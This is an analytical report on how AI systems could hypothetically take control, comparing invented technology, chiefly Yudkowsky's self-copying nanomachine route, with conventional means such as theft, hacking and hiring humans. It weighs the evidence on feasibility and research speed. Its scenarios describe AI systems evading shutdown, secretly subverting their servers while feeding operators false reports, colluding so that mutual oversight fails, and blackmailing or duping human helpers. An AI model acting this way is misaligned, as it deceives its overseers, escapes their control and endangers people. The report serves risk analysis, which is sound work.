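# AI takeover by invented technology or by conventional means: what each route demands

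## What a takeover argument must show, and two ways to measure a route

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A large part of the debate is about whether AI systems would ever want such control, and another part is about how they could get it. An AI system starts out as software on somebody else's computers, so anyone who claims it could end up in charge must explain how it would get there. A route is the chain of means it would use, and the routes in the literature differ a great deal.

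In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives the example of an AI system that works out how to build microscopic machines that copy themselves. It gets a person to make the first batch, and the machines then carry out the takeover. In a second example, AI systems steal money, hire people over the internet and hack the computers that companies and governments depend on. Holden Karnofsky argues for a version of this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, based on the number of AI systems there could be. The first example requires a discovery, while the second mostly requires a lot of competent work of a kind that people already do.

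Both stories assume that the AI systems aim to take control and act together to do so. Karnofsky states this premise openly and asks only what would happen if it were true. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes how his team likewise asked whether an AI could succeed and left open whether it would try. Unlike Karnofsky, the team began with the hunch that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. From here on, this report grants the premise to isolate the question of means.

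Assuming that AI systems want a takeover and cooperate is a large concession, though. Even before nanotechnology or hacking comes up, it rules out an obvious reply to any takeover story, which is that many companies and governments will have AI systems and these will keep each other in check. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman discusses takeover routes with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and points out that several safety schemes count on one AI policing others, which fails if all of them are interested in a takeover and move at the same time. Conclusions about means therefore cover only how hard takeover would be for AI systems that want it and cooperate, not how likely such systems are.

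### Three tasks

A complete route has to get three things done.

The AI systems must keep humans from shutting them down. Shulman notes that people could still physically destroy the servers even after the AI systems had won full control of the software on them. The AI systems remain vulnerable to this until they have something robust that doesn't depend on humans, or until they control human society. In the meantime, they can hide. Giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, so in Shulman's scenario the AI systems secretly subvert the machines they already run on while their operators keep receiving reports that all is well. The AI systems can also acquire their own property through human allies. Cold Takes describes allies renting land and servers, which would attract little notice because they would officially belong to people.

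They must also overcome human resistance by winning a fight, or bind it by using threats, dependence or a good offer so that people who would resist have too much to lose by doing it. Karnofsky imagines an AI-held site with enough destructive potential, and enough human allies, that governments hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries now.

The AI systems must also either keep humans working or do without them. Chips need electricity, power stations need maintenance, and worn-out hardware needs factories and mines to replace it. Doing without people requires self-sufficiency, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined in January 2026 as follows: if every human suddenly dropped dead, the AI systems, together with their chips, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. The definition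 covers deployment as well as skill, so an AI that could in principle run every power station is not self-sufficient while people still run them.

The tasks can conflict. A war that breaks human resistance may also break the electricity grid, in which case the AI systems would complete the second task but fail the third. The self-copying machines appeal to people making the argument partly because they would complete all the tasks at once, since they would run on sunlight and air and would not depend on human industry. AI systems that relied on money, hacking and hired people would have to complete the tasks separately and survive the intervals between them.

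### Takeover is a lower bar than extinction

To take over, AI systems must complete the first two tasks. If they are safe from shutdown and have contained human resistance, people can stay at their jobs, which mostly accomplishes the third task. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical work.

Extinction is different because it removes the workers an AI's supply chain depends on. AI Impacts, a research group, observes that an AI puts itself at risk if it kills everybody before it can run its own supply chain, so one that means to outlive humanity has to become self-sufficient first. An AI indifferent to its own survival could skip that step, and the same group mentions murder-suicide among humans as the precedent. The result would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet the definition of takeover because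 nobody would be left in control.

The difference between takeover and extinction matters when reading the sceptics. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its aims, and the ability to carry on without human support. He judges each of his team's extinction scenarios immensely challenging to carry out, though not impossible. But the objective is part of the premise already granted, and takeover does not require self-sufficiency, so his verdict applies to a more demanding outcome than takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied to his team's work at RAND that an AI which had gained control would be in no hurry, since it could arrange extinction later with ordinary tools. That seems right as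 far as it goes, and it makes the earlier event, the loss of control, the one to examine.

### How big a lead is enough

Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of "technological and other advantages" that permits complete world domination. The words "and other" leave the source of the advantage open, though people often read the term as a claim about superweapons. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks, for instance, whether a project could reach such an advantage by disinformation and persuasion alone. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage can carry out the first two tasks, but the definition does not specify whether it also has robots to run the mines.

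The capability needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the defenders. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every future attack. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. Probably no state in history has met it. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not enough to rule afterwards.

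There are few clear historical examples. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's concept opened by the researcher Katja Grace (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that the Spaniards were also helped by epidemics, hostages and crowds of local rebels. A later reply argued that an AI would find malcontents too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The participant who proposed the conquests also suggested the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which met the objection that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The atomic bomb is therefore a doubtful example of takeover by a newly invented weapon, and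 the Spanish conquests depended largely on alliances.

### Invented technology and conventional means

Invented technology is technology that no one has built yet, such as machines that copy themselves by placing individual molecules. The AI must first research and develop it. Conventional means use only steps that people have already carried out, even if never at the scale or speed the scenario requires. One example is stealing money by computer, which Shulman notes the North Korean government does around the world for revenue. Others are hiring strangers electronically and hiring criminals under false pretences.

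Conventional steps and inventions differ in the kind of evidence available. A conventional step has a record of who has tried it, how often it worked and how defenders responded. For an invention, we have at best theoretical arguments that physics permits it and guesses about how long development would take. Defenders likewise have police forces and security teams to deal with theft, but nothing for a device nobody has seen.

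The distinction between invented and conventional means is a matter of degree. Pathogens fall near the middle. States have run biological weapons programmes, including the large illicit Soviet one that Shulman mentions, but a pathogen able to bring down civilisation has no precedent, and someone would have to develop it. Shulman expects AI systems to favour this field early because, like hacking, it depends more on knowledge than on large stocks of equipment. Manufacturing also ranges from conventional to invented. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a progression from human labourers directed by AI, through fully autonomous robot factories, to nanotechnology. The labourers exist, the robot factories partly exist, depending on how strictly one takes the word "fully", and the nanotechnology does not exist.

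Most routes combine invented technology with conventional means. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines begin with an internet connection and a bribed or persuaded helper, both of which are conventional. Karnofsky's AI systems spend some of their money on developing advanced weapons. Bostrom's book also combines the two. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's summary of its sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" useful for taking control of the world: technology research, hacking, social manipulation, making money, strategic planning and improving one's own intelligence. It therefore makes more sense to classify each step of a route than the route as a whole, and to ask of each invention whether something that already exists could replace it.

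### Measuring capability

Routes differ in how capable the AI must be, and capability has a quality side and a quantity side.

Quality is how good the thinking is. Expert-level AI, which does remote intellectual work about as well as a skilled professional, is towards the lower end of the range that matters here. Karnofsky describes it as a system that can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. Superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field of thought, is at the upper end. Bostrom describes superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", a definition he concedes is vague and which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in a critical lecture.

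Real systems will fall at different points on this scale for different capabilities. Sotala argues that an AI needs only certain crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare, and could be mediocre at everything else. How much of each it needs depends on how good the world's defences are. People also dispute how much power the upper end of the scale would give an AI. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a closer comparison.

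Quantity, or AI population, is the number of copies of AI systems running at one time. A hundred million expert-level copies can staff a great many operations at once, even if none of them is a genius. Bostrom treats faster minds as a third form of superintelligence, separate from better minds and more minds, and Grace explains in *Superintelligence 5* why speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. For work that splits into independent parts, such as deceiving a thousand different people, extra copies help nearly as much as extra speed.

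### Measuring the research

The other measure, the required research speed-up, applies to whatever a route has to invent. It is the years of research the route needs at today's pace, divided by the calendar years available. If a weapon is 50 years of ordinary research away and the AI systems have 2 calendar years, research must run 25 times as fast as it does now. A ratio of one or less means today's pace is fast enough. The ratio is zero for a step people have already carried out, although doing it at an unprecedented scale may still require a very large AI population.

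Both numbers in the ratio are hard to estimate. The numerator, the research time, is a forecast about something nobody has built. The denominator, the time available, depends on how long the AI systems can stay hidden, or on how soon humans would replace them with newer models. If the research might take 20 to 200 years and the time available might be six months to five years, the required speed-up ranges from 4 to 400. Some claims imply higher factors. Patel's introduction to the Shulman interview describes AI making thousands of years of intellectual progress in a month, and even one thousand years in a month is a factor of 12,000.

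A population a hundred times the size of today's research workforce may not speed up research a hundredfold. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that, by his own count from four lists of major advances, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of scientists. He blamed bad organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One person's tally is weak evidence, but the explanation matters for AI because a large AI population might organise itself better than universities do but could not restore the supply of easy discoveries.

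The remaining possible source of speed is quality, and here informed people disagree. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, is mostly about robots, but Cotra also raises a second branch, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-replicating machines without going through humanoid robots. She finds it hard to put the probability of that branch very low. Lee thinks such technology could plausibly take decades to develop. Cotra says they disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than top humans could discover radically new technology.

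## Molecular nanotechnology: from ordered DNA to self-copying machines

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which machines smaller than a living cell build things, including copies of themselves, by putting each molecule in an exact position. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has yet built such a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used it as his main example of how an AI system could overpower humanity. It depends more on invented technology than any other route to takeover.

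### The route, step by step

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) describes an early version of this scenario. The AI first learns to predict how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of small molecules that a cell strings together according to its DNA, and its folded shape determines what it does. Once the AI can design proteins for particular jobs, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools someone into receiving the vials and mixing them. The proteins form a crude machine that accepts instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker next to the beaker. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week.

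The version in *AGI Ruin* is shorter and has a more violent ending. The helper does not know that an AI is involved. The mixture forms a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds machines that Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria. These copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the world on high-altitude winds, hide in human bloodstreams and kill everybody at the same moment.

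The first steps are conventional and require few assumptions. People order DNA online every day, and an expert-level AI with a bank account could probably do the same and hire a helper.

The protein step is a much bigger assumption. The AI must design a set of proteins that fold correctly and fit together into a working, programmable machine when someone who doesn't know their purpose mixes them in a beaker. The closest thing in nature is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. It shows that a programmable molecular machine can exist in water, but it makes only proteins.

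The largest assumption is that a soft protein machine can build a stiff machine out of a different material. Living things make hard materials such as bone and shell, but not by placing atoms one at a time according to a plan. The stiff machines must then work outdoors, find their own energy and raw material, copy themselves without piling up errors, and act together on a signal or a timer.

### Why Yudkowsky uses this example

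Yudkowsky uses this scenario as a concrete example of a general claim, not as a prediction. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that a mind with enough cognitive power and a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. People have worked out in some detail what nanotechnology could do without breaking any known physical law. Yudkowsky calls it his "lower-bound model" because he reasons that a superintelligence could do at least that well and would probably find something better.

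Showing that the machines cannot exist, or that no one could develop them in the time available, would remove the lower bound, but arguing that an AI would choose an easier method does not affect it. Without the lower bound, Yudkowsky could still be right about what a superintelligence could do, but he would need a different example or an argument that needs no example. He does have other examples. *AGI Ruin* lists building nanotechnology among several abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, along with hacking enough computers to build a smarter successor and manipulating people like machinery.

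The example also has to make the AI self-sufficient, so the self-copying machines must make chips and power supplies as well as kill. This route therefore requires a general-purpose factory. Drexler had such a factory in mind, which is one reason his work suits the argument.

### Drexler's physics

Most of the analysis Yudkowsky relies on is in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis. In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule and presses it against the exact spot where it should bond.

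The obvious difficulty is heat, which makes everything at this scale jitter. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, its tip typically strays by √(kT/s) at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so this arm would nearly always reach the right atom, while a floppy one would often miss. This is why Drexler wanted very stiff materials, and why diamondoid comes up so often.

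Drexler estimated that one device could carry out more than a million operations per second, and that a manufacturing system could double its own productive equipment in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. These estimates assume the machinery already works. *Nanosystems* gives much less detail on how to build the first machine with existing tools, although he suggested starting from engineered proteins, and Yudkowsky borrows that idea for his route.

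### Seventy doublings

A picogram, a trillionth of a gram, is roughly the mass of one bacterium. A thousand tonnes, or a billion grams, is 10²¹ times as heavy. Growing from one to the other takes about 70 doublings, because 2⁷⁰ is about 10²¹. If each doubling takes an hour, the whole process takes slightly less than three days. At Drexler's 10,000 seconds per doubling it takes about eight days, and at a day per doubling it takes ten weeks.

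Growth like this is hard to notice until it is nearly over. Halfway through, after 35 doublings, all the machines together weigh about 0.03 grams, while the final doubling adds 500 tonnes.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the machines can keep up the pace, though. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. At that rate one cell would produce a thousand tonnes of descendants within a day, but the bacteria always run out of food first.

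Energy and material do not rule out fast copying by machines that live on air and sunlight. Carbon isn't scarce, since around five cubic kilometres of air contain a thousand tonnes of it. Separating carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. In full sunlight, a picogram machine about a thousandth of a millimetre across would catch enough energy to make one copy in about a minute if it wasted none, so doubling in an hour would need an efficiency of only one or two percent. Growth would stop at night and slow down wherever the machines shaded each other.

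Assembly is more of a problem. A picogram of carbon contains about 50 billion atoms, so a machine would have to place 14 million per second to finish within an hour. At Drexler's estimated speed, this would take about 14 devices working in parallel. They would also have to make so few mistakes, or correct them so reliably, that each copy could make another working copy for seventy generations.

### The dispute with Smalley and the 2006 review

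The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the buckyball, a football-shaped carbon molecule. In 2001 he published two objections. The first was that fully controlling a reaction would require controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, and there isn't room there for that many manipulating "fingers", which must themselves be made of atoms. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom that bonds to a tool well enough to be carried may not come off.

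Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without gripping each atom, and argued that a tool needs only to bring the right reactive molecule to the right place. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but objected that they work in water, so a factory based on them could make only the sort of thing that biology makes. He added that Drexler had not explained what chemistry would work without water. Drexler answered that mechanosynthesis would use neither enzymes nor a solvent. They didn't reach agreement, and it is hard to see how they could have, because neither had an experiment that tested the point.

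A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 as part of a report on the government's nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems would eventually carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, although one could calculate these things in theory. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

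Yudkowsky treats the theoretical analysis as solid enough to support his lower bound, but the committee thought nobody could yet be confident about its performance figures. The committee was writing about what humans could predict in 2006, and a superintelligence might predict better. But then the argument depends on the superintelligence's ability, and the published analysis supports it less than the phrase "lower bound" suggests.

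### The attempt to build with diamond

The longest account of attempts to build molecular nanotechnology is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. The central group was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group planned first to demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond, then to build complex structures, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish everything except the factory by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

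Nearly all of their published work was theory or simulation. titotal goes through one paper, from Smalley's opponents in the argument, on a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is a small cage of carbon atoms with germanium or silicon at the corners that hold the pair. The pair readily bonds to the surface when the tool is lowered, but pulling the tool away runs into Smalley's sticky finger problem. The pair is now attached at both ends, and the calculation showed that coming away with the tool took less energy than staying behind. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind in 4 runs out of 5, and the silicon tool failed every time.

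A later paper disputed the result, using a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool deposited the carbon every time. titotal thinks it strange that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but admits to not knowing enough about the method to judge. Readers of the post suggested reasons the new result might be right, including that the first simulation had neglected vibrational energy. Improving the method changed the simulated outcome from mostly failing to always succeeding, so such simulations aren't a safe guide to what real atoms will do.

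The first paper also found a problem with using many tools together. If two tools meet, their carbon pairs can fuse, or one can pull a hydrogen atom off the other and become useless. Builders could keep the tools apart, but mass production depends on a great many of them working together.

The only experimental team to join the collaboration was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had become known as a critic. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* reproduces a document that Freitas wrote before applying for a patent on such a tool. It mentions that Moriarty had posted technical objections to one of Freitas's two proposed methods for making the tool. Moriarty's group began work on diamond in 2008. Ten months later they had a few poorly resolved images of the surface, and after about a year they switched to silicon.

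Moriarty told titotal that diamond is harder to work with than silicon. When the microscope's tip loses its sharp end on silicon, researchers can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they must move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare. A simulation of the reaction itself includes none of these problems. The team did get a mechanical switch to work on silicon by flipping atoms with the tip, but this did not involve building anything.

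In 2023 titotal judged the field "fairly dead" and noted that the collaboration had not placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. He guessed that at the current rate self-copying factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had a poor forecasting record. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. But a reader of the history pointed out that Drexler had picked diamond as a deliberately hard test case, not as a necessary step, so a failure with diamond doesn't show that every such factory is impossible.

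### Diamondoid or "covalently bonded"

Part of the dispute is about what "diamondoid" means. To most chemists, a diamondoid is one of a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. On its website, Molecular Assembler, the Nanofactory group uses the word for any stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds, including carbon nanotubes and sapphire, which contains no carbon. The earliest use of "diamondoid bacteria" that titotal could find was in a tweet by Yudkowsky in September 2021.

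Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that there was no known way to build a diamond lattice mechanically. A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons. titotal replied that the new term was worse, because every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds and so the phrase didn't describe anything new.

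The links along a protein chain are strong, but much weaker forces hold the chain in its folded shape, and Yudkowsky thinks that machines with strong bonds throughout could be far tougher than anything alive. He explained why nature hasn't produced them in the discussion of titotal's follow-up post, *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Natural selection, he replied, can only reach a design through small changes that are each useful at the time. An engineer can change many parts at once, so the absence of diamond bones in nature is little evidence that they are impossible.

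titotal's answer is that a builder often wants weak bonds. Assembly means attaching and detaching things over and over, and strong bonds make the detaching harder, as the simulated tool had shown. Both could be right, since a tough machine may be useful to have and very hard to make. For the lower bound, though, the change of material comes at a cost. Drexler could calculate so much because stiff parts behave predictably. As another commenter observed, machines without that stiffness would work more like living cells, in which molecules drift about, steps succeed only some of the time, and other machinery has to repair and recycle the failures. If Yudkowsky gives up diamond for some unspecified material, he avoids the problems of diamond but can also rely on less of Drexler's analysis.

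### Carbon on silicon in 2026

Freitas and Merkle had continued their work in a private company while the field looked inactive. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* (Allis, 2026), a blog post by Damian Allis, a scientist there, gives the company's history. A Canadian banknote printer bought it in 2017, and it is now called CBN Nano Technologies. In May 2026 the company reported placing carbon atoms mechanically.

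Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample and measures a tiny electric current between them. In their version, a flat silicon chip took the place of the tip, and the sample held tall molecules, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The molecules were used both to image the chip and to add carbon to it. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating to make a reactive spot, uncapped a molecule's carbon pair, switched off the voltage, and pressed the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When the team pulled the two apart, the carbon stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent.

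They then wrote an X out of nine pairs of atoms, and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-atom chains. Building two of these chains side by side took four transfers in a row, and the last succeeded in 84 percent of attempts.

The tool's release of the carbon bears on the sticky-finger objection. For small model molecules, the calculated strengths of the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the chip differed by only about one percent, and the difference slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool. A fuller simulation did reproduce the release. Site preparation also mattered a great deal. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports using the same tool on bare silicon, where it left carbon behind only 54 percent of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. This stickiness can be useful when the aim is to remove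 atoms. After a redesign that mainly replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, the tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero.

The company's results are good evidence against the view that mechanical placement of carbon can't work at all, but they provide little evidence about whether a factory could work. Allis, who is an interested party, goes too far when he writes that they resolve the feasibility debate. The carbon work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and Future Timeline (2026) noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The company wants to commercialise the method, and Blue and colleagues state that their data are not public. At a 93 percent success rate per placement, 100 placements in a row would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. People can inspect the result and fix some mistakes, as this team did,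 but they would have to do so for a machine with billions of atoms. The team also did the building with a laboratory microscope, and nothing in the experiment copied itself.

### The gap in the middle

The 2026 experiments support the later stage of Yudkowsky's route, in which stiff machinery places atoms, while progress in protein design supports the early stage. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He says this question has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. He has a point, because critics raised the objection confidently and AlphaFold 2 undermined it.

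But predicting the shape of a given protein is easier than designing a new one to do a job, though design has advanced too. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, which describes enzymes designed from scratch that speed up the splitting of a common type of chemical bond. Natural enzymes do this routinely. The nanotechnology route needs something far more complex, a system of many proteins that takes instructions and builds things out of non-protein materials.

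Neither line of research has produced the middle step, from a beaker of proteins to a stiff machine that places atoms. The company's experiments start with a microscope, a vacuum chamber and molecules that chemists made for the purpose, rather than with proteins. titotal doubts that the biological start helps much, and asks why a tool would work better held by a wobbly protein machine than under precise computer control. An AI could skip the proteins and work with microscopes, but it would then need a laboratory with staff, and the route was attractive because it needed only an internet connection and one duped helper.

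### What the AI would have to be able to do

Opinions on whether a self-copying factory is possible depend on the material. One commenter on titotal's history gave an 80 percent chance that a diamondoid one is possible in principle, and 95 percent if any material is allowed. titotal put the diamondoid version between 0 and 10 percent, but was more than 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible. They disagree mainly about diamond and how long the work would take.

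For this route to work, the AI must design a kind of machine that has never existed, with very few trials. *AGI Ruin* makes a related point about training: a developer couldn't run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so an AI able to build it must apply what it learned elsewhere to a problem far outside its experience. Working covertly would limit trials further, because each experiment requires an order, a delivery and a helper who mixes the vials and reports the result. Each failure takes days and gives somebody another chance to become suspicious. The AI would therefore have to calculate most of what a laboratory normally learns by experiment.

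Expert-level AI could not do this as the story describes. Skilled professionals have worked on parts of the problem for decades, and in 2026 they were placing carbon atoms two at a time. A very large AI population might get further through the amount of work it could do, if it had laboratories. Whether it could do so fast enough depends on how much AI can speed up the experiments. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that AI systems would be able to take over by simpler means well before they could do anything like this. Yudkowsky's version, with one beaker and about a week, requires a superintelligence that can predict the behaviour of new molecular machinery far more reliably than the published simulations can.

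## How fast research must go to produce an invented weapon

In Yudkowsky's early story, the AI has about a week to do work that titotal estimated would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if anyone could do it at all. Even an AI that gave itself two years would have to do the research at least 30 times faster than the current rate.

Even an AI that can read a book in seconds may struggle to reach that pace, because inventing a new kind of machine also involves ordering parts, cleaning surfaces, cooling samples and waiting for results. These steps take just as long however quickly the researcher thinks.

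### What remains when thinking takes no time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

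The same arithmetic works for a research programme. Suppose the programme would take N years at today's pace, and a share b of that time is laboratory work. AI speeds up the thinking by a factor s and the laboratory work by a factor e. If the two kinds of work take turns, the programme lasts

T = N[(1 − b)/s + b/e]

years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second term doesn't change at all.

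titotal's guess gives N = 60. Nobody has measured b for nanofactories, so the values of b here are only illustrative. If b is 0.1, the programme contains 54 years of thinking and 6 years of laboratory work, and an AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs the 6 years. To finish in two, it must also make the laboratory work three times as fast. If b is 0.5, 30 years of laboratory work remain, and finishing in two years requires e = 15.

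| Time left with unlimited speed of thought | e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 6 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| b = 0.5 | 30 years | 10 years | 2 years |

Most of the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first increases in speed. With b = 0.1 and no change in the laboratory, thinking 100 times as fast shortens the programme to about six and a half years, and thinking 1,000 times as fast saves only another six months.

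The 60-year figure is the weakest number here. It describes the pace of a field in which hardly anyone works. A reader of titotal's post knew of two or three private companies in it. People could probably go faster without AI by paying for more microscopes and staff. But 60 years was a minimum. If the true figure were 200 years, b = 0.1 would leave 20 years of laboratory work.

e can be read broadly as any saving in laboratory time, whether an AI does fewer experiments, does each one faster or runs many side by side. If it needed a fifth as many experiments and ran each three times as fast, e would be 15. Most of the dispute about nanotechnology timelines is over how large e could get, especially how many experiments an AI would need.

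### Whether a better mind needs fewer experiments

Yudkowsky thinks that a much smarter mind would learn far more from each observation. According to *AGI Ruin*, one bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. At that theoretical limit, which human researchers fall far short of, 20 yes-or-no tests would be enough to pick the right design from a million equally likely ones.

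Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* dramatises how much a patient civilisation might learn from a little data. In the story, humanity receives a coded signal at one bit per second, notices after about five hours that the signal has started to nearly repeat itself, and works out that it encodes a picture. However, Yudkowsky also decided what the data contained.

The *If Anyone Builds It* page lists practical ways for a reasoner to spend less time on experiments. It can look for the answer in old data, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests in parallel instead of one careful test, or combine several tests and do the extra work of separating the results. It can also build equipment that does the experiments faster. If ten possibilities remain, it can sometimes skip the test by building a device that works in all ten cases.

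All of these happen in ordinary science, so the question is how much time they save. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and which finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. The project is a good example of researchers removing a bottleneck, but it went only about 1.15 times as fast as planned, and it had well-funded laboratories working in the open.

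Their other main example is Einstein's general relativity. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so a careful thinker could have accepted it before the famous test during the solar eclipse of 1919. This is a fair point about evidence, but general relativity is a compact theory, and astronomers had spent a long time measuring Mercury's orbit before Einstein needed the result. A nanofactory would have thousands of parts made of materials that nobody has built with, and no one has collected comparable data for it.

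*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that some experiments can't be skipped because they test how the physical world behaves, so even a superintelligence would need good laboratories, specific experiments and a series of prototypes. The argument is strongest where a calculation might leave something out. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert. It reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. By contrast, physicists in the 1940s correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Both groups were excellent, but the bomb's designers could not tell from their calculation that it left out a reaction.

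A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but the nanotechnology route depends on a long chain of predictions, and a mistake in any of them means the AI must do more experiments.

### Simulation and AlphaFold

The 20-test limit assumes the AI knows what each of the million designs would do in each test. For new molecular machinery, it would have to simulate this, and titotal, who does such simulations for a living, thinks they will not replace experiments. The quantum equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly, so chemists use approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

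The computation required by one standard high-accuracy method rises with the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies it by 128. A million times as much computing power would let a chemist handle only about seven times as many atoms. Less demanding methods scale better but make more errors, and a change of method turned the simulated germanium tool from a near-total failure into a complete success.

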